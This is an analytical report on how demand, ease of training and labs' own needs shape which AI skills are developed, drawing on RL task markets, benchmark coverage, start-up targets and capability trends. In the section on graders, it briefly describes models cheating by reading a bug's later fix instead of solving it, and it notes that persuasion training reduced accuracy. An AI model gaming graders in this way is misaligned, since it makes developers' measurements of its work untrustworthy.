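Wong gives a different reason why people may keep this work. In his model, AI learns from records such as text, which don't contain first-personal experience, or what someone registers in their own body while living through a situation. A teacher who senses that a pupil has stopped listening is using a skill that relies on this experience. Wong calls skills that AI can learn from records "distributional".

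What matters in the model is how far one kind of skill can replace the other within a task. Call first-personal skill H and distributional skill D, and suppose that H has a weight of 0.2 in the task. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, a standard formula for such a task gives

```
output = 1 / (0.2/H + 0.8/D)
```

A person with one unit each of first-personal skill (H) and distributional skill (D) produces one unit of output. An AI with a hundred times as much distributional skill but no first-personal skill produces nothing, however cheap its computing power becomes. If the elasticity were 2 instead, the same AI would produce 64 times as much as the person. Wong concludes that people will always do the tasks that need some first-personal skill and in which little can replace it.

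That conclusion depends on AI having no first-personal skill. If it had a quarter of a person's skill, the AI in this example would produce about 1.24, more than the person. Recordings of lessons and therapy sessions, together with the pupils' and patients' later outcomes, might partly substitute for first-personal skill. The improvement among Therabot's users suggests that a chatbot can do at least some of a therapist's work without having felt anything.

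Wong also ranks 746 occupations by how much they depend on caring for, coordinating and influencing people. Customer service representatives score high, along with nurses and primary school teachers. Yet a chatbot at IKEA resolved nearly half of customers' inquiries, many of which were probably simple questions about deliveries. A job's interpersonal content is therefore a poor guide to whether customers will accept a machine.

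### People who could never afford a person

A preference for human service matters less when people cannot get it. Someone who cannot pay for a therapist, or who would wait months for one, is choosing between a chatbot and nothing, so the waiting list in the Therabot trial was the right comparison for that person. The gains in Sierra Leone are also encouraging because many families there cannot get private tutoring.

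Cheap AI could therefore help far more people than human services do and still bring in little revenue. If 10,000 people each pay a therapist $600 a month, an app that charges $10 a month needs 600,000 subscribers to earn the same amount. A government or charity could buy the service for people who cannot afford $10. But if a school system paid $5 a year for each of 10 million pupils, the developer would receive $50 million, about what Anthropic earned every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

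Such a contract could still be profitable for a start-up that adapts an existing model, or for a large laboratory if the work cost it little, but it would not commercially justify much of a frontier laboratory's training budget. Public funders could change that by agreeing in advance to buy a tutor that passed a trial. Public programmes that guaranteed a market for vaccines led companies to test more of them.

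### Why spending is low

People who want tutoring, advice or company from AI often use a free product. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) reports that only 4.5% of American consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August. The top 10% of spenders accounted for about half of the spending in Moore's data, and they were especially likely to buy tools for coding, office work and creative projects. Moore works for Andreessen Horowitz, which backed Character.AI. The firm's new rankings leave out products designed mainly for sexual content, so they understate spending on some kinds of companionship.

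People have so far been willing to pay little for AI companionship, despite the hours they spend on it, but revenue is growing rapidly, which could mean that the market is young. Product quality is a more serious problem in teaching, where trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps at all. If quality is the main obstacle, spending should rise once an AI tutor produces consistent gains without a teacher in charge. Legal risk matters most for therapy and for products that minors use, because one terrible outcome can cost more than many subscriptions bring in.

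The most widespread problem seems to be that companies struggle to capture the value their products create. Students replaced Chegg with free chatbots, Character.AI turned to free models, and an AI tutor would have to be far cheaper than a human one to reach most families. Customer service avoids much of this problem because employers already have a budget for the work and can see how much they save.

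Advertising could let developers earn more from conversation without charging users. Moore notes that nearly all consumer AI revenue has come from subscriptions and usage charges, and suspects that this has limited how widely AI is used. Character.AI's advertising grew quickly but brought in only about 21 cents per user each month. A company with a larger advertising business, such as Meta, might earn enough from companionship to justify a separate training budget for it.

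## Where training, benchmark and start-up effort goes

Weak sales of AI tutors and companions give laboratories a reason to neglect the skills those products need, but do not prove that laboratories do so. Training budgets are mostly secret, but outsiders can see some of the work. Laboratories buy practice tasks from suppliers, who talk to journalists and investors. Researchers publish benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Start-ups advertise the jobs their products can do.

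### From task to score

Suppliers usually sell a reinforcement learning environment, the simulated workplace where a model practises, together with a set of tasks. Each task has an instruction and a grader.

A bug in an open-source program can become a training task. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how builders search GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for a bug fix that came with tests. They restore the program to its state before the fix, tell the model to fix the bug, and use the tests to grade the result. They first check that the task works by applying the original programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix is applied, and afterward all the failing tests must pass and the tests that already passed must still pass.

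Suppose the model then makes 64 attempts, and each scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise. If four succeed, the average score is 0.06. Common training methods compare each attempt with that average, so a success counts as +0.94 and a failure as −0.06. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the four successful attempts.

Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. Several people told Barber and Denain that a model should succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task when training starts. One interviewee suggested that a laboratory might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The laboratory then has to find harder tasks to make further progress.

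Software has a large head start here because programmers have been writing tests for their own use for decades. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that began with about 450,000 code changes from GitHub and kept 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Teachers and managers have no comparable public store of finished work with graders attached. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which can supply tasks that other laboratories don't have.

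Training models on office tasks takes more building work. Suppliers hire developers to copy a website or an application so that a model can train on it without disturbing real customers. A simple copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks.

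Graders make mistakes even on software tasks. If a copy of a program includes its later history, the model can look up the fix instead of working it out, and training would then reward cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named protection against this as a key mark of quality. Passing tests is also weak evidence that code is well designed. Laboratories therefore spend a good deal on making software reliably checkable.

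### What laboratories buy

Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees described the market as it stood in early 2026. Mathematics and coding tasks had come first, and office workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record, were growing quickly. One founder expected these workflows to "explode", explaining that laboratories strongly favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". On this account, a task is most attractive when it is both in demand and verifiable.

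Ease of checking may not be the only thing that decides which tasks laboratories buy. Mathematics tasks, for example, are cheap to write and easy to grade, yet one interviewee thought that purchases of them might be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematical skill transferred less well to other work. These are only two people's impressions, and laboratories may also need fewer mathematics tasks because their models have become so good at the subject.

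Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. A few months later, high-quality software tasks were selling for more than $10,000, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Computing costs help explain why laboratories pay so much for training tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. One training run then costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. A laboratory that saves $500 by buying a badly made task could waste several times as much on computing. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories accept this argument, but the conclusion follows if the assumptions are correct.

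Nobody has good figures for total spending. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature, reports that investors and insiders put AI laboratories' spending on training data at more than $10 billion that year, most of it by about five companies. The SemiAnalysis discussion also gives a figure of more than $10 billion for 2026. Both figures cover every kind of training data, and because they are only lower bounds, they don't show how fast spending is growing.

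Suppliers' revenue is more informative. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% came from companies that build general-purpose models. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). A year earlier, it was valued at $10 billion.

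Estimates of spending on RL environments alone vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected the laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would reach only $250 million. Much of the difference could be because the $1 billion was a plan, while Wing VC was estimating actual contracts.

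All these sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If five laboratories equally shared an annual data budget of $10 billion, each would spend $2 billion, about 5% of what Anthropic spends on computing at its current annual rate. The tasks laboratories buy therefore help show what they want their models to learn, but spending on those tasks is a poor measure of the total they spend on teaching it.

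Kourabi and Patel found that coding environments were in the greatest demand in January 2026. They believed Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen environment companies, focusing on code but buying more for computer use and biology. OpenAI bought from fewer suppliers but spent more overall, because it was trying to improve in many areas at once. Separate teams at Google DeepMind bought environments mainly for coding and computer use. Spending on music, photography and design had also picked up.

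Mercor has since bought Deeptune, a start-up that spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which agents can practise. Foody says that laboratories "want models that do economically valuable work". As a supplier, he has an obvious reason to say this, but by buying Deeptune, Mercor has staked a lot of money on laboratories and other customers continuing to buy office tasks.

Training can work with fairly few such tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes a guide in which Mercor trained an open model from China's Alibaba on 1,928 tasks. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At $200 to $2,000 each, 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. A large laboratory could afford that many for almost any occupation, even one with a modest market, so the price of tasks is unlikely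 to be the main reason for neglecting teaching. The lack of a trustworthy grader and the other uses for scarce computing power are more plausible reasons.

Chinese laboratories buy similar products with less money. EconoTimes cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, and a finding by the newsletter ChinaTalk that Mercor had apparently sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts the whole Chinese budget for core advanced data at no more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), so either the two estimates cover different purchases or one is wrong. The 虎嗅 article also reports a price of around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complex workflow across several tools, which is within the American range.

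### Conversation and social skills

Purchases aimed at interpersonal skills are harder to find. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a growing interest in multi-turn conversations between a model and a user, but the main areas they described did not include teaching, care or companionship. Kourabi and Patel give an example in which the model has to deal with a person but is still producing software. Halfway through a programming task, someone messages it through a copy of Slack to ask for a different feature.

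A training environment for tutoring would need a pupil. Another language model could simulate one, but it might respond as if it understood fractions after any fluent explanation, and the tutor would then learn to give fluent explanations rather than effective ones. A laboratory could check the simulated pupil against recordings of real pupils, but this would take time and money before the first training run.

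Spending on environments also doesn't cover much of the training that laboratories do for conversation. Developers used human feedback to make models more helpful and agreeable before they bought coding environments, and Barber and Denain note that people in the business tend to treat the two separately. Surge AI, which 茄子 describes as a specialist in human feedback and expert preferences, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes report cited by 虎嗅. That is about twice what Mercor earned in the first half of 2026. People who compare answers for Surge judge code and facts as well as tone, so only part of this money went towards conversation.

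Kourabi and Patel add that OpenAI gives the consumer version of ChatGPT special training in how to behave. Laboratories therefore do spend money on making models pleasant to talk to, but there is much less evidence that they spend it on achieving results such as a pupil's progress.

Laboratories could be doing some of that work without disclosing it. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had begun building substantially more environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and xAI has recruited "AI tutors", people who train its models, since it was founded. A laboratory that wanted to surprise its rivals with a good teaching model would have reason to do that work in-house.

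### What agent benchmarks cover

Benchmarks are easier to study because researchers publish them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work Americans do. The paper includes benchmarks that require a model to act in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and that have at least some tasks resembling real work.

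They sorted the tasks using two classifications from O\*NET, one by field, from broad job families down to particular duties, and one by skill, with 41 activities such as "getting information". They gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and both classifications, and asked for every category that applied. Building a sales report, for example, might count towards both business and computing, and towards several skills. Two people checked 90 examples, and their agreement with the model was about 90%.

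Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 read a sample of the 72,342 tasks. They drew five at a time from each benchmark and stopped when new ones added almost nothing to the range of work covered. The sample came to about 300 tasks for most of the larger benchmarks and 10,288 overall. This method keeps huge benchmarks from dominating, so WebShop, an online shopping test with 12,251 tasks, counts for no more than a benchmark with 300.

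Computing and mathematics had by far the most examples. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the research, gives the number as 8,622, about 45% of the 19,179 that Wang and colleagues count across all fields. (The total exceeds the number of sampled tasks, presumably because most tasks belong to more than one field.) Wang and colleagues estimate that computing and mathematics account for only 7.6% of American employment.

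| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The figures in the middle column need some care because they rely on a language model's labelling of every task in an occupation as either digital or physical. Persuading a valued employee not to resign involves little physical work, so the model may have labelled such management tasks digital, even though software couldn't easily take them over. The share of management work that agents could do is therefore probably below 88%, but management would still be badly underrepresented if the true share were half that.

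Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that these skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, after weighting each occupation by how important the skill is to it. The total is 5.5%, although the paper says they cover less than 5% together. If employment were divided equally among the 41 skills, each would have about 2.4%, so benchmarks give these two far more attention than their roughly average shares of employment would suggest. Interacting with other people is part of most jobs, but only two of the 43 benchmarks belong to the "social" category.

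Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains this pattern better than employment or economic value does. Benchmark authors favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. The best evidence is management, where total earnings are high but there are few benchmarks.

Software skill can serve many fields. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, writes code to do office work. Wang and colleagues agree but argue that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to other fields. A model that writes a flawless program to sort insurance claims may still get wrong which documents the insurer accepts as proof of a loss.

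It is also hard to tell whether benchmark authors choose programming because it is convenient or because they know it well. Many are computer scientists at universities, who can judge a program themselves and download thousands of examples for free, but would need a company's help to obtain records of its managers' decisions. They also have nothing to sell, so their choices are weak evidence of how a laboratory with customers would behave. A large wage bill for managers does not prove that they want to delegate their decisions.

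Companies that make their own benchmarks choose differently. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from large sectors of the economy, with tasks written by experts who average 14 years of experience. It covers the widest range of work of any benchmark Wang and colleagues examined, but its 220 public tasks make up only 2% of their sample. APEX-1, described in Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, tests investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. All four are highly paid jobs that depend heavily on clients or patients. But each of its 400 tasks consists of a single exchange, so the benchmark doesn't test how a model responds when a client objects or a patient becomes upset during a conversation.

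*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the opposite complaint to Wang and colleagues'. It says that benchmarks for professional work, including GDPval, follow economic value too closely and ignore what workers would like to hand over. The complaints can both be true, because *JobBench* describes a few recent tests designed around paid work, while Wang and colleagues describe the whole field, where such tests are a small minority. *JobBench* also used economic value to choose its own occupations, first keeping those whose workers wanted automation and then ranking them by total wages.

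Benchmarks both reflect and influence training. 虎嗅 reports that some Chinese data companies sell sets of tasks drawn from the same sources as a benchmark, so that a developer can raise its score before a release. A laboratory that buys such a set is training for tasks that a benchmark author found convenient, which may not match what its customers need. But a high score can attract customers, so demand may still play a part.

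### Which jobs start-ups target

Start-ups must persuade investors that somebody will pay for their products, so their choices should follow demand more closely than a university's do. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024) examined almost 1,000 AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. They used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to compare descriptions of each company with descriptions of more than 1,000 occupations. A company matched an occupation if the model judged that its product could replace at least one of the job's essential tasks. Each occupation's score depends on how many companies matched it.

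General office clerks had the highest score. One matching company sold an assistant that plans corporate events, and another helped businesses build multilingual assistants that answer phone calls. Data scientists, computer systems managers and market research analysts also scored high. Judges, athletes and pediatric surgeons scored low, as did the health care and education industries.

Fenoaltea and colleagues argue that the danger of a serious mistake, more than technical difficulty, keeps founders away from the work of judges and surgeons. Judges are a better test of this than surgeons, who need skilled hands, because much of a judge's work consists of reading documents and reaching decisions. But there are few judges, and courts are difficult customers for a new company, so a small market could also explain judges' low score.

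The comparison with earlier indices is more persuasive. Those indices rank occupations by how far AI's abilities overlap with the abilities a job needs, and many occupations with highly educated workers score high. Start-ups had targeted only some of these. Technical possibility alone therefore did not determine which occupations founders targeted, though the study cannot show how much expected sales influenced their choices.

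In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over tasks they performed. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks. AI specialists rated how well current systems could do the same tasks. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on balance favoured automation, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work.

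Shao and colleagues then matched Y Combinator companies to the tasks. They report that 41.0% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. If the dividing line was the middle of the scale, about 54% of tasks were in that group, so choosing tasks at random would have put about 54% of the matches there. They also found no significant difference in the average number of companies per task between the tasks workers wanted automated and the rest. They call the 41.0% figure a critical mismatch, which is too strong. It is safer to conclude that start-ups did not favour unwanted tasks and that workers' wishes influenced them modestly at most.

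One would expect this if start-ups respond to buyers, because an employer usually pays for software and the worker only uses it. Occupation made more difference, and the five occupations with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis. AI use also differed greatly from workers' wishes for automation. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's chatbot in the winter of 2024–25.

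For 47.5% of tasks, workers also wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, they most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. Employers may overrule them, but a company that sells an autonomous agent can expect some resistance from the people who would work beside it.

Both studies describe an earlier market. Fenoaltea and colleagues published theirs in December 2024, before Claude Code existed, and Shao and colleagues finished their survey three months after its release. Both also count companies without weighting them by size, so a start-up that failed within a year counts as much as one that raised a billion dollars.

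Venture investors are putting money into companies that supply training data. They valued one, AfterQuery, at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion by September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. Another, Bespoke Labs, announced in July that it had raised $40 million. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia next year. The investors evidently expect laboratories to keep buying tasks, but the valuations do not show which occupations those tasks will cover.

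Mercor's own forecast may matter more for the order of development. 茄子 reports that the company expects start-ups and large corporations to bring in more of its revenue than model developers by 2028. Foody says a company can train an open model on its own work for a fraction of what a frontier laboratory spends. A bank could then pay directly for a model that applies its lending rules, without waiting for a laboratory to prioritise lending. Customers' needs would influence training more directly, although training would still start from the open model's existing abilities. This is a supplier's forecast for investors, and model developers still provided about nine-tenths of Mercor's revenue in mid-2026.

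### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

| | Training purchases | Agent benchmarks | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and data | Highest demand | About 45% of examples | Among the main targets |
| Office work | Growing quickly | Far fewer examples than computing | Office clerks scored highest |
| Management | Rarely reported separately | 1.4% of examples | Managers of computer systems scored high |
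| Dealing with people | Human feedback, few environments | Two of 43 benchmarks | Some telephone assistants, few products for health or education |

The most useful difference between start-ups, laboratories and benchmark authors is in how much they focus on office work. Start-ups had made it a main target by the end of 2024, and laboratories were buying more of it for training by early 2026, while benchmark authors still concentrated on computing. The organisations that need paying customers moved towards office work faster than researchers who do not. Ease of checking helped, since a program can check whether an agent entered the right figure in a customer's record. But computing is easy to check too, so ease of checking alone does not explain why laboratories and start-ups moved into office work when they did.

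The high score for managers of computer systems is weak evidence of demand for strategic AI, because a company counted as a match if its product could replace one essential task, and these managers do technical and administrative work as well as planning. Simulated businesses such as *Business Arena* and *CEO Arena* are better evidence of interest in strategy. Wang and colleagues' list includes neither, so the 1.4% for management may already be out of date.

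Interpersonal work gets little effort in every column, but some of it is counted under other categories. A customer service agent has to find an order, issue a refund and calm an angry customer. A supplier could sell practice for all three tasks as an office workflow, and Llama 3 matched a telephone assistant to office clerks. The low figures for interpersonal skill are therefore more reliable for teaching and care than for customer service, where practice on the tasks a program can check often includes the conversation too.

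## Testing demand against ease of training and laboratories' own needs

Laboratories and start-ups moved towards office work before benchmark authors did, which suggests that paying customers have some influence on which AI capabilities are developed first. Software is little help in judging how much, because market demand, ease of training and laboratories' own needs all favour it. Asking what each explanation would predict on its own is more useful.

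If demand alone decided the order in which AI capabilities developed, AI would first become good at work with large budgets, such as management and customer service, and pure mathematics would come near the end. If ease of training alone decided it, AI would first master tasks with plenty of examples or an automatic grader, such as mathematics and data entry, whether or not anyone would pay for them. If laboratories' own needs decided it, AI would first learn the skills their staff use all day, and it would learn to process insurance claims only to the extent that those skills carried over.

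Some comparisons come close to separating these explanations. Management, like software, has a large wage bill, but the work is much harder to check. Data entry is easy to check but has a small wage bill. AI research includes many tasks that laboratories badly want done, and a program can grade only some of them.

### Progress on long tasks

According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), AI models' time horizon on software and research tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. Three more doublings at four months each would bring the best models to about 40 hours by now, a full working week.

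That figure is only an extrapolation. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

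METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

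Agents also do less well on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete inside two laboratories with the length extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length is 33 times the length measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the length measured inside Google. Naam had to convert scores on Epoch AI's capability index into hours, which adds error, but real tasks are also messier than test tasks.

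Outside software, GDPval measures how often experts judge a model's work to be at least as good as a professional's. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, the best model's rate was 47.6%. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower score at about the same time. It collected 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved a great deal since, so the score doesn't show what they can do now, but the reasons it was low are still informative.

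Length was probably one reason, since the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, well beyond the time horizon of any model then available. Many projects also involved design, where Mazeika and colleagues found that work could satisfy every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The work is also cheap. The projects' 6,000-plus hours of labour were worth a little over $20 an hour, while American software developers earn about $71. Whether developers of AI follow demand or ease of training, they would put this work behind software.

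*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more recent trial of six models on ordinary work at Epoch AI. None of them met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. Epoch AI's work is mostly research and writing, so the result may not hold for a bank or a call centre.

### Tests of social skill

The start-up Sierra created τ²-bench, a customer service test that a program can grade. One model handles support cases while another plays the customer, and the program checks whether the problem is fixed, for example whether the customer's mobile data works again. When Sierra introduced the telecoms cases in June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7%.

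Progress here has been as fast as in software, in a field with paying customers and a clear measure of success. But the test covers only the checkable part of the job, so a model that restores a customer's connection while being curt with them can get full marks.

Persuasion is also fairly easy to measure, because a survey can record a change of opinion minutes after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. Using larger models or personal information about the listener made less difference. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate, so a laboratory that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to hold back, even if advertisers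 would pay a lot for persuasive models.

Even early chatbots received high ratings for emotional support. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's answers to 195 patients' questions with answers that doctors had posted on a public forum. The professionals rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who mostly wrote short replies, and the patients did not rate the answers, so the study measured how caring the answers sounded to health professionals.

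Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a negotiation contest between AI agents that people had instructed in different ways. Warm agents reached more deals, and dominant ones tended to claim a larger share. Since the differences came from written instructions, the underlying model must already have had much of the skill.

All of these results are at least a year old, and current models may do considerably better. The results suggest that AI learned to sound warm and argue well with little special effort from laboratories, and that it improves quickly at social tasks once there is a fast way to score them. Trials of tutoring and therapy, which test for lasting effects on people, take much longer and have produced less consistent results.

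### Why the scores have no common scale

Suppose a model's time horizon rises from five hours to 40 while the share of its answers that people find empathetic rises from 45% to 60%. Nobody can say which skill improved more. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like the Celsius scale, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a measure, whether even a single improvement counts as large or small depends on the test.

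METR's own measure has this problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A better comparison is when AI matched a competent person in each field. This requires no common unit, but the result depends on which person is chosen. For empathy, a volunteer doctor on a forum is a lower standard than a therapist with an hour to spare.

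Scores also differ between kinds of agentic work. METR found in 2025 that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on it. Many data entry jobs involve copying figures between programs on a screen, so if models could not read the screen reliably, the work was harder to train than its easy grading suggests. That would weaken what looks like the best evidence against the ease-of-training explanation, which is that laboratories turned to software before data entry even though data entry is so easy to grade. The small wage bill for data entry may then have had less to do with the delay.

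### Mathematics

Progress in mathematics is the hardest to explain by market demand. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models.

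Few people buy mathematical proofs. If 50,000 research mathematicians each paid $200 a month for AI, they would spend $120 million a year, about what Anthropic earned every 16 hours in the third quarter. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, though he expects some of the ideas to prove useful eventually. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

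One reply is that a little demand is enough if the cost is also low. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so even at $1,000 per attempt the total would be $4 million, which a large laboratory could justify as advertising. But this covers only the use of a finished model, not what OpenAI spent on teaching it mathematics. This reply also mostly supports the ease-of-training explanation, because it relies on low cost rather than strong demand to explain why the capability was developed.

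Automatic checking helped keep the cost low. Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can grade an attempt without a mathematician. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate. But OpenAI's model solved only 9% of the 4,000 problems, all of them mathematical, so a problem can be easy to grade and still too hard to solve.

Another reply is that mathematical skill transfers to work that does sell, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, cites Yo Shavit's suggestion that OpenAI's investment in proofs and reinforcement learning could give it an advantage in AI research. Mowshowitz doubts this and thinks Anthropic's specialities matter at least as much. One of the founders who spoke to Barber and Denain also thought mathematics transferred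 less well than other skills. But Mowshowitz points out that much AI research can be checked too, since anyone who makes a program faster can measure the gain. Laboratories could then reuse the training method even if the mathematical skill itself transferred poorly.

The remaining reply is that solving major problems brings prestige, which can attract customers, investors and staff. OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems that used only about $2,000 of computing at the prices it charged for its earlier model Sol. It did not report trying Sol on the same problems, and Mowshowitz suspects that a comparison would have made worse marketing. Within a day, Alpöge had solved five of the ten with Anthropic's Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Both companies evidently wanted credit for the solutions.

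Prestige alone does not explain why laboratories chose mathematics, though. A laboratory whose AI tutor reliably doubled children's progress would probably become at least as famous. Mathematics let laboratories win prestige quickly, with results they could prove to sceptics, so the prestige depended partly on how easy the results are to check.

Demand may have more influence on what happens next. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks why anyone would pay the electricity bill for proofs that no person values. Once the famous problems are solved, laboratories may have little reason to keep spending on mathematics for its own sake.

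### Fluent conversation

AI conversation reached a high standard years before coding agents did, and before any company had earned much from it. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs in 2020, mainly because it had learned to predict a huge amount of human writing. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, and its popularity revealed a demand that nobody had measured.

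This is evidence for ease of training, but only if "ease" means more than verifiability. No program can reliably grade a good conversation, but the internet contained so many examples that models learned to converse without such a grader. Demand may still have helped indirectly, because expected future sales attracted the money for large training runs, but it did not single out conversation as the skill to develop.

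Customers did influence the next step. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's models were trained on people's ratings, using requests that came mostly from customers of its developer service. People preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Pretraining had already made the models fluent, and comparatively little further work turned them into a product that did what customers asked.

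### Laboratories as their own customers

Laboratories are also among the heaviest users of AI. In a June blog post described by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude produces more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic therefore depends heavily on its own product, although the amount of code shipped is not a direct measure of progress.

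OpenAI's researchers are heavy users too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, about 35 times what Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code customers seem to spend. The most intensive users reach $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, but when a company is short of chips, it gives up sales or other research for its staff to use them.

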